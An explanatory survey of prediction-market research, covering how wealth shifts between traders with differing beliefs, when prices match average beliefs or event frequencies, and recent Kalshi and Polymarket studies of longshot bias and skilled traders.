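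In the two-trader example, the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's is multiplied by 1.5 each time the event happens and divided by 1.5 each time it doesn't. If the event happens 60 times in 100, the optimist ends up with about 3,300 times as much as the pessimist. Wealth shifts much more slowly when beliefs are closer. Against a trader who believed 55%, the optimist would have only 1.7 times as much after 100 events with the same results. If the events were US presidential elections, that would take 400 years.

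Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result beyond log utility. They assume that everyone is equally patient, that total consumption stays within fixed limits, and that markets are complete, meaning people can buy a claim that pays a dollar in any particular circumstance. Under these assumptions, traders who are less accurate than someone else end up consuming almost nothing, whatever their attitude to risk.

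The argument starts from the efficient division of risk. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that two traders gave in advance to everything that has happened so far. At every date, for some constant k,

u₁′(c₁) / u₂′(c₂) = k × P₂ / P₁.

If the first trader is less accurate, P₂/P₁ grows without limit. The second trader cannot consume more than the total, so their marginal utility cannot fall to zero. The first trader's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, so their consumption shrinks towards zero. The proof requires marginal utility to be infinite at zero consumption, as it is for log and CRRA utility but not for CARA. Risk aversion affects only how fast this happens. If both traders in the example had a γ of 2, the optimist would consume 58 times as much as the pessimist after those 100 events, rather than 3,300 times.

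### When the most accurate trader does not win

A more patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index equal to the logarithm of the trader's discount factor β minus the average log loss from having wrong beliefs. Only traders with the highest index can survive.

Suppose traders bet on one event a year, each with a true chance of 60%. One trader knows this and has a discount factor β of 0.95. Another believes the chance is 55% and has a β of 0.96. The second trader's error lowers their index by 0.005, but their greater patience raises it by 0.010, so they end up with almost all the wealth. Apart from the discount for time, the price settles at 55 cents.

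In incomplete markets, where traders cannot bet on everything they disagree about, the survivor can be whoever saves the most. Blume and Easley describe two traders who can buy only one asset. One correctly expects it to double their money each period, and the other expects it to triple. Both have a γ of 0.5 and the same rate of impatience, at which the accurate trader saves 25% of their wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5%. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. If they could bet on the asset's return, the optimist would lose the bets, and the optimist's share would shrink toward zero instead.

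The example depends on the optimist saving more because of the mistake. With log utility, both traders would save the same amount, and with a γ above 1, which is more realistic, the optimist would save less. The survivor could then be a pessimist. Incomplete markets can therefore favour some mistaken traders, but not necessarily optimists.

The requirement that total consumption be bounded also matters, because real economies grow. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) show that the accurate trader still wins in a growing economy if both traders have the same utility function and its relative risk aversion is bounded, as it is with CRRA. They find that the result can't be extended much further.

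### Moving prices with very little money

Traders can affect prices for a long time even while losing nearly all their money. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models a share that pays once, at a distant date. In one case, two log-utility traders start with equal wealth, and one underestimates the growth of the share's payoff by nine percentage points a year. After 25 years of average news, and 25 years before the payoff, the pessimist has 1% of the wealth. The paper's price formula implies that the share is still 8.5% cheaper than it would be without the pessimist.

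The pessimist's remaining money is all in bets on very bad outcomes. The other traders would have little left in those outcomes, so a dollar paid then is worth a great deal to them, and small purchases of bets on those outcomes have a large effect on the price of the bets. Those outcomes affect the share price even though they are unlikely.

Traders in this model consume only at the end, so they cannot differ in how much they save. An optimist can then outlast an accurate trader. If both have a γ of 2 and the payoff's volatility is 15% a year, this happens when the optimist overestimates growth by up to 4.5 percentage points. The accurate trader is too cautious to maximize the growth of their wealth, and a little optimism offsets that caution.

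### When the crowd beats its best member

Selection can also make the price less accurate. Suppose the true chance in the two-trader example is 50%, so that the 60% and 40% traders are equally wrong and the first price is exactly right. Over 100 events, the number of occurrences and the number of non-occurrences will typically differ by about ten. A gap of ten leaves one trader with 98% of the money and the price close to 60 or 40 cents. Blume and Easley show that such traders take turns holding nearly all the wealth, so the price never settles.

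Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, found conditions under which the price stays more accurate than any trader's own opinion. The traders must err on opposite sides of the truth and partly trust the price. In their example, the true chance is 50%, one trader's own view is 40%, and the other's is 70%. Each trader's belief is an average of that trader's own view and the price.

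| Weight the 40% trader gives to their own view | Weight the 70% trader gives to their own view | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | The 40% trader takes over and the price is 40 cents |
| 20% | 90% | The 40% trader takes over and the price is 40 cents |
| 100% | 20% | Both survive, but the price is no more accurate than the 40% trader |
| 20% | 20% | Both survive and the price stays near 49 cents |

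In the last row, if the price fell to 40 cents, the 70% trader would believe 46%, which is closer to the truth than the other trader's 40%. The 70% trader would then win money and push the price back up. If the price rose to 70 cents, the 40% trader would be more accurate and would push it down.

Trusting the price in this way is the same as staking less than the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that a trader who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is one-fifth the trader's own view and four-fifths the price. Many gamblers stake less than the full Kelly amount, so the assumption is plausible.

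But caution is a disadvantage when some trader is already close to the truth. When all 100 simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, money moved more slowly to the accurate ones. After 150 events, the observed frequency had settled near 50%, but the price was still fluctuating. The price behaved like a weighted average of past outcomes in which an event 17 rounds ago counted half as much as the latest one.

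### Why a price can react too little to news

Wealth also changes hands before an event settles, because news changes the value of contracts that traders already own. News that arrives before anyone has bought a contract makes nobody richer, and the price reacts less to it.

The three log-utility traders who gave an event chances of 20%, 30% and 90% settled on a price of 46.7 cents. When evidence tripled everyone's odds, the price rose to 72.4 cents without any trade. The contracts' gain in value had raised the optimist's wealth from $100 to $145, so the highest belief counted for more in the price. If the same evidence had arrived before the first trade, each trader would still have had $100, and the price would have been the average of their beliefs, 65.2 cents.

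That market could not clear at 72.4 cents, because the optimist would want only 120 Yes contracts and the other two would want 229 No contracts. The same underreaction occurs among risk-neutral traders with limited budgets. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, show that it disappears with CARA utility, because wealth then has no effect on demand.

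An outsider who started from 46.7% would now put the probability at 72.4%, and would expect later news to push the price up from 65.2 cents. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that this explains momentum, the tendency of share prices that have risen to keep rising for some months. They also derive a reversal over longer periods, which also occurs in share prices. The model fits a newly opened contract better than an established share, whose owners already have something to gain or lose when the news arrives.

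### Sentiment that follows the market

Among traders who already own shares, good news makes optimists richer and gives their beliefs more weight in the next price. Martin and Papadimitriou (2019) model this in *Sentiment and Speculation in a Market with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, using log-utility traders who each have a fixed belief about the chance of good news on any given day. Optimists borrow to buy the asset and pessimists sell it short. After a run of good days, the market looks more optimistic, although nobody has changed their mind, until bad news moves wealth back to the pessimists. The traders foresee these swings and want a lower price to compensate for them.

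In one example, a bond matures in 50 days and pays $100 unless all 50 days bring bad news, in which case it pays $30. Traders' beliefs about the chance of good news on any given day are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The median trader thinks the chance of 50 bad days in a row is less than one in a quadrillion, but the bond costs only $95.63.

Each bad day moves money to the pessimists. After n bad days, the wealth-weighted average probability of another bad day is (n + 1)/(n + 2). These averages imply a 1 in 51 chance of 50 bad days in a row (½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × 50/51), which makes the bond's expected payoff $98.63. The remaining $3 is a risk premium, because the bond is the only source of wealth in the model.

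After the first day, the bond will be worth $100 if the news is good and $91.62 if it is bad. A trader who gives good news a 45% chance expects a price of $95.39, which is less than today's, and so sells the bond short. The trader does this even though they think the chance of default is about one in ten trillion, and will probably buy the bond back within two days.

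## How close are real prices to average beliefs and to the frequencies of events?

Researchers can compare a price with the average of traders' beliefs or with how often such events happen, and a price can match one but not the other. The three log-utility traders who gave an event chances of 20%, 30% and 90% set a price of 46.7 cents, which equals their average belief. If such events happen a third of the time, that price is 13 points too high. Risk-neutral traders with the same beliefs set a price of 33.3 cents, which would match that frequency but be 13 points below the average belief.

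### Prices and stated beliefs

Exchanges record orders but not beliefs, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz had to find evidence of beliefs elsewhere. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the exchange Tradesports. In polls, about 62% of people with an opinion thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry, but that figure is a share of people rather than a probability.

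Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders' beliefs were spread out like the public's. They searched for sets of beliefs in which 62% of people put the probability above 50% and the market clears at 55 cents. Across three shapes of distribution and seven attitudes to risk, the average belief was between 54.2% and 58.6%. This was a lenient test, because a price near 50 cents is usually close to the average belief in theory anyway.

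Wolfers and Zitzewitz had better data on American football. An online contest asked players for the probability of a win in every professional game and awarded 100 − 400(w − q)² points, where q is the stated probability and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A player who says 70% gains 64 points if the team wins and loses 96 if it doesn't. Players score best on average by stating what they believe. They gave 1.4 million answers over four seasons. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the two-fifths of players who often answered 0 or 100%, a losing strategy that some may have used to chase a prize.

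Market prices were close to the average answer. Where the two differed, the price was further from 50 cents than the average was, as theory predicts when relative risk aversion (γ) is above 1. A γ of 5 fitted best.

Another comparison used a survey of US consumers in 2002 and 2003, who on average put the chance that a share fund would gain at least 10% in a year at 31%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated from option prices what a contract on that event would cost, and found that a γ of 1 or 2 best reconciled this price with the consumers' beliefs. But people who own shares are already richer when the market rises, so they would pay less for a contract that pays out then. The model leaves this out, so it may overstate γ. Wolfers and Zitzewitz don't consider either estimate robust, but both are evidence against Manski's assumption that traders are risk-neutral.

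Angelini compared Kalshi prices with economists' forecasts of monthly inflation. Kalshi lists contracts on whether inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3% and so on, and the average forecast implied by their prices stayed close to the median forecast in a Reuters poll of economists. When the previous inflation figure had been 0.1 points above the economists' forecast, the gap between the Kalshi and Reuters forecasts changed by only 0.002 points on average, with a standard error of 0.011. The same surprise raised the price of a contract on inflation above 0.3% by about 4.7 cents, even with the economists' current forecast held constant. The median forecast doesn't include a probability that inflation will exceed 0.3%, so it can't show whether the contract's price matched what economists believed.

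### An experiment that measured traders' own beliefs

All these comparisons used the beliefs of people who were not necessarily the traders. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, asked the traders themselves for their beliefs. They put 440 people into 40 laboratory markets of 11. In each of 12 periods, a computer chose one of four urns of 100 marbles, which held 47, 49, 51 and 53 blue marbles respectively. A contract paid 100 if most of the marbles in the chosen urn were blue.

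Each trader received a different number within five of the true one. A trader told 44 knew that blue was in the minority, while a trader told 50 had learned nothing useful. Before trading, the traders stated beliefs close to what their numbers justified.

Mantovani and Filippin also measured attitudes to risk with an investment task, then placed the bolder half of each session in one market and the more cautious half in another. The average γ was 0.23 in the bolder markets and 1.41 in the more cautious ones, which should have led to different prices.

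| Blue marbles | Contract pays | Average belief justified by the clues | Predicted price, bolder traders | Predicted price, cautious traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0 | 28.8 | 40 | 25 |
| 49 | 0 | 40.9 | 47 | 38 |
| 51 | 100 | 59.1 | 53 | 62 |
| 53 | 100 | 71.2 | 60 | 75 |

Half the markets used a call auction, in which traders submit orders without seeing anyone else's and all trades happen at one price. The others used a continuous double auction, in which traders see orders and trades as they happen. Kalshi and Polymarket also use continuous double auctions.

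Attitudes to risk had no detectable effect on prices. Cautious traders were predicted to push prices 9 to 15 points further from 50 than bolder traders would. In the double auctions, the actual differences were 3.9, 3.7, 0.8 and −0.2 points, from the lowest urn to the highest. With 20 markets of each kind, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, but the predicted effects were large.

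The trading format did matter. Closing prices in the double auction did not differ significantly from the average belief, while prices in the call auction stayed too close to 50. Mantovani and Filippin had expected the call auction's prices to be closer to the average belief, because traders there have less chance to learn from each other.

People in the double auction did not learn the truth from prices. Traders whose clue ruled out a blue majority gave it a 4% chance before trading and 13% afterwards, moving towards the price and away from the right answer. Mantovani and Filippin suggest that people trade as if they were less sure than they say. Someone who thinks the chance is 4% might at first bid as if it were 25%, and competition for trades in the double auction may reduce this caution. Mantovani and Filippin do not claim that prices will always settle at the average belief.

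A price equal to the average belief would also have been a poor forecast in this experiment. Contracts priced at 59 or 71 would have paid every time, and contracts priced at 29 or 41 would never have paid, because the 11 clues together always identify the urn. When each trader has only part of the evidence, the average belief is too close to 50%.

### Longshots on Polymarket

Comparing prices with frequencies requires only prices and results, so the samples can be very large. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had kept the contract until the event was settled. The result for unlikely outcomes depends on how they averaged the purchases.

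| Weighting | Return on contracts bought below 10 cents | Return on contracts bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar spent counts equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.39% |

Polymarket groups related contracts into events, such as an election with one contract for each candidate. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in events with the most longshot spending. The −19.3% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%.

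The probabilities implied by prices were nearly right even where returns were very poor. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents paid an average of 1.17 cents per contract, and those contracts paid out about 0.23 percentage points less often than that price implied. The errors were larger in the middle of the range. With every contract weighted equally, those priced from 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those priced from 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 percentage points more often.

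The bias was absent in sports and clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, where longshots lost money and favourites gained whether Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave equal weight to each contract or to each dollar.

### Political, sports and weather prices

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar difference between subjects in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le grouped trades by subject and by time left until the contract closed, and fitted this equation to each group:

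log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If a is zero and b is one, prices match frequencies. If b is above one, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below one, they are too extreme. This table converts Le's Kalshi estimates of b into the frequency that a 70-cent price implied, assuming for simplicity that a is zero.

| Subject | Last hour | 1 to 2 days before | 2 to 7 days before | More than a month before |
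|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |

Politics still stood out when Le measured the gap between prices and frequencies without this equation. The gap averaged 11.7 points in politics and no more than 2.2 points in any other subject. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, though less so. The smaller differences in the table are less certain, because trades on the same event all succeed or fail together. Once Le allowed for that, about half of the variation between groups of Kalshi trades was noise.

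### The last ten minutes of a game, and combined bets

Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices almost exactly matched how often contracts paid out between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game, but not in the last ten minutes. In hockey, contracts that cost 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out, and those that cost well over 50 cents nearly always did.

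The leading team's contracts were too cheap. Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets overpay for the other side to limit their losses, but that would have made those contracts too expensive. The apparent mispricing may come from measuring time backwards from the end of the game, because nobody knows in advance when that will be. If a losing hockey team equalises late, the game usually goes to overtime, so trades made before the goal may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades that do fall there would then come mostly from games without a comeback, and the losing team's contracts would look overpriced even if every price had been right.

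Kalshi also offers parlays, bets that pay only if several results all happen. If each price is the right probability and the results are independent, a parlay should cost the product of the separate prices. Moshrefi checked this for 12,639 parlays on separate games. Those with two to four results typically cost almost exactly the product. The typical markup was 1% for five results, 7% for eight and 31% for eleven, although few parlays had that many. A parlay on eleven results priced at 80 cents each should cost 8.6 cents, and a 31% markup raises that to 11.3 cents.

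Parlays priced at 30 cents paid out only about 24% of the time. The markup can't account for the whole gap, since it averaged about 3% over the full sample. The parlays cover only 15 days and many of them probably share the same games, so a few upsets could explain the rest.

### Risk preferences, fees, thin trading or error?

In theory, attitudes to risk can pull prices towards 50 cents if γ is below 1. This could explain the political prices only if political traders were much more willing to take risks than the football data suggest. Hedging is also a poor explanation, because it raises the price of whichever outcome people fear and so does not consistently make favourites too cheap.

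An older explanation of the favourite-longshot bias is that bettors have a taste for long odds. Some Polymarket accounts do buy longshots repeatedly. The 10% of accounts that most favoured longshots over six months did 27% of the spending on them the next month. These accounts lost 22 cents per dollar, and other buyers lost 20. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take the similar losses as evidence against the idea that a distinctive group of gamblers sustains the bias. This evidence is weak, because anyone who buys an overpriced contract loses money, whoever raised its price. A better argument is that other accounts did almost three-quarters of the buying.

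Fees are too small to explain the political gap. Kalshi charges about 1.5 cents on a 70-cent contract, which would not deter anyone who thought it was worth 83 cents. Le estimates that the average fee was slightly higher in sports than in politics, although prices were far more accurate in sports. On Polymarket, longshots also lost money in markets without fees. Some kind of charge is a more plausible explanation for parlay prices, but Moshrefi can't distinguish its effect from that of demand for lottery-like bets.

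In nearly every subject, prices were closer to 50 cents more than a month ahead than in the last hour, which fits the cost of locked-up capital. But that cost is too small to explain why political prices are so far off a week ahead, since tying up 70 cents for a week at 4% a year costs about a twentieth of a cent. Some Polymarket events let sellers use the same dollar to back contracts on several candidates. If locked-up money caused the bias, buyers of longshots should have lost less in those events, but they lost more.

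Thin trading explains some of the losses on longshots. When every contract counts equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. When every dollar counts equally, they lost 22% and 18%, so most of the money was lost for some other reason. Losses on longshots were also largest, at 29%, in the markets with the most previous trading.

Mistakes about probability probably explain the weather prices. Le suggests that traders overreact to forecasts in the last day or two. The cause is probably not a general tendency to overrate unlikely events, which should also have appeared in sports prices. For politics, Le tentatively suggests that traders with strong opposing convictions hold prices near the middle. Prices would also stay near the middle if traders did not pool their evidence, as in the urn experiment. Neither study can distinguish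 between these two explanations.

### Whose beliefs move the price?

In an April 2026 working paper, Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung argued that an informed minority of traders makes Polymarket accurate. They used the records of 1.72 million accounts, which traded $13.76 billion from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko's *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) explains how they separated skill from luck.

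The researchers took accounts that had traded on at least ten events. They kept the contract, size, price and time of every trade but randomized, event by event, whether the account had bought or sold, then recalculated its profit. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account skilled if its real profit was higher than at least 95% of the random ones.

Suppose an account spends $10 on a 50-cent contract in each of ten events. If it wins eight times, it makes a $60 profit, but random choices would do at least as well 5.5% of the time, so the account counts as lucky. If it wins nine times, random choices would do at least as well only 1.1% of the time, so it counts as skilled.

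This method classified 3.1% of accounts as skilled and 29% as lucky. Another 61% lost money, but no more than chance could explain, and 6.4% did worse than chance. A 5% threshold will always let in some accounts that were just lucky. Persistence is stronger evidence of skill: 44% of the accounts labelled skilled on one set of events kept the label on a different set, compared with about 5% expected by luck. In studies of mutual fund managers, roughly 10% keep the label.

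The skilled accounts' trades predicted the next price changes and the final outcomes, and Gómez-Cram and co-authors credit them with most price discovery, the process by which information gets into prices. The Jerusalem Post reports that these accounts also tend to react first to news. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram describes another paper by the same four economists, in which prediction markets forecast 78% of outcomes correctly one day before companies announced their earnings, compared with 62% for analysts.

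As Nechepurenko points out, the test that labels traders "skilled" does not distinguish an expert on basketball statistics from someone with classified information. It also leaves out anyone who trades on only a few events. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant with using secret knowledge of an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Gómez-Cram and co-authors looked for such cases separately and flagged 1,950 accounts that seemed to exist only to trade on a single event.

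The skilled 3.1% still amounts to 54,477 accounts, and if their owners know about different things, prices combine information from many people. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, recommends small, select crowds for forecasting, which still means combining opinions. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that skilled accounts also need others to profit from. On Polymarket, the winners' profits came from the accounts that lost money, about two-thirds of the total.

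The finding does rule out interpreting the price as an average in which every trader's opinion counts equally. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports strong evidence from real prediction markets for Kyle's model, in which an informed trader's orders move the price. It adds that a market's organiser does not need to know who is well informed. Large trades do not reliably identify well-informed traders. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that trades of more than 100 contracts took place at less accurate prices than single-contract trades.

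*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested whether political prices on Kalshi depend on who trades there. Among people who had made more than 100 trades, the dollar-weighted direction of trading did not differ significantly by party, sex or age. Most of that money came from people who traded on both sides. The study concludes that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal informed trader, whoever else is in the market.

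But Kalshi's prices also closely followed those on Polymarket, on Betfair and at bookmakers, and the study doesn't show where each price was first set. A trader can profit by buying a contract on one exchange and selling it for more on another, without any opinion about who will win.
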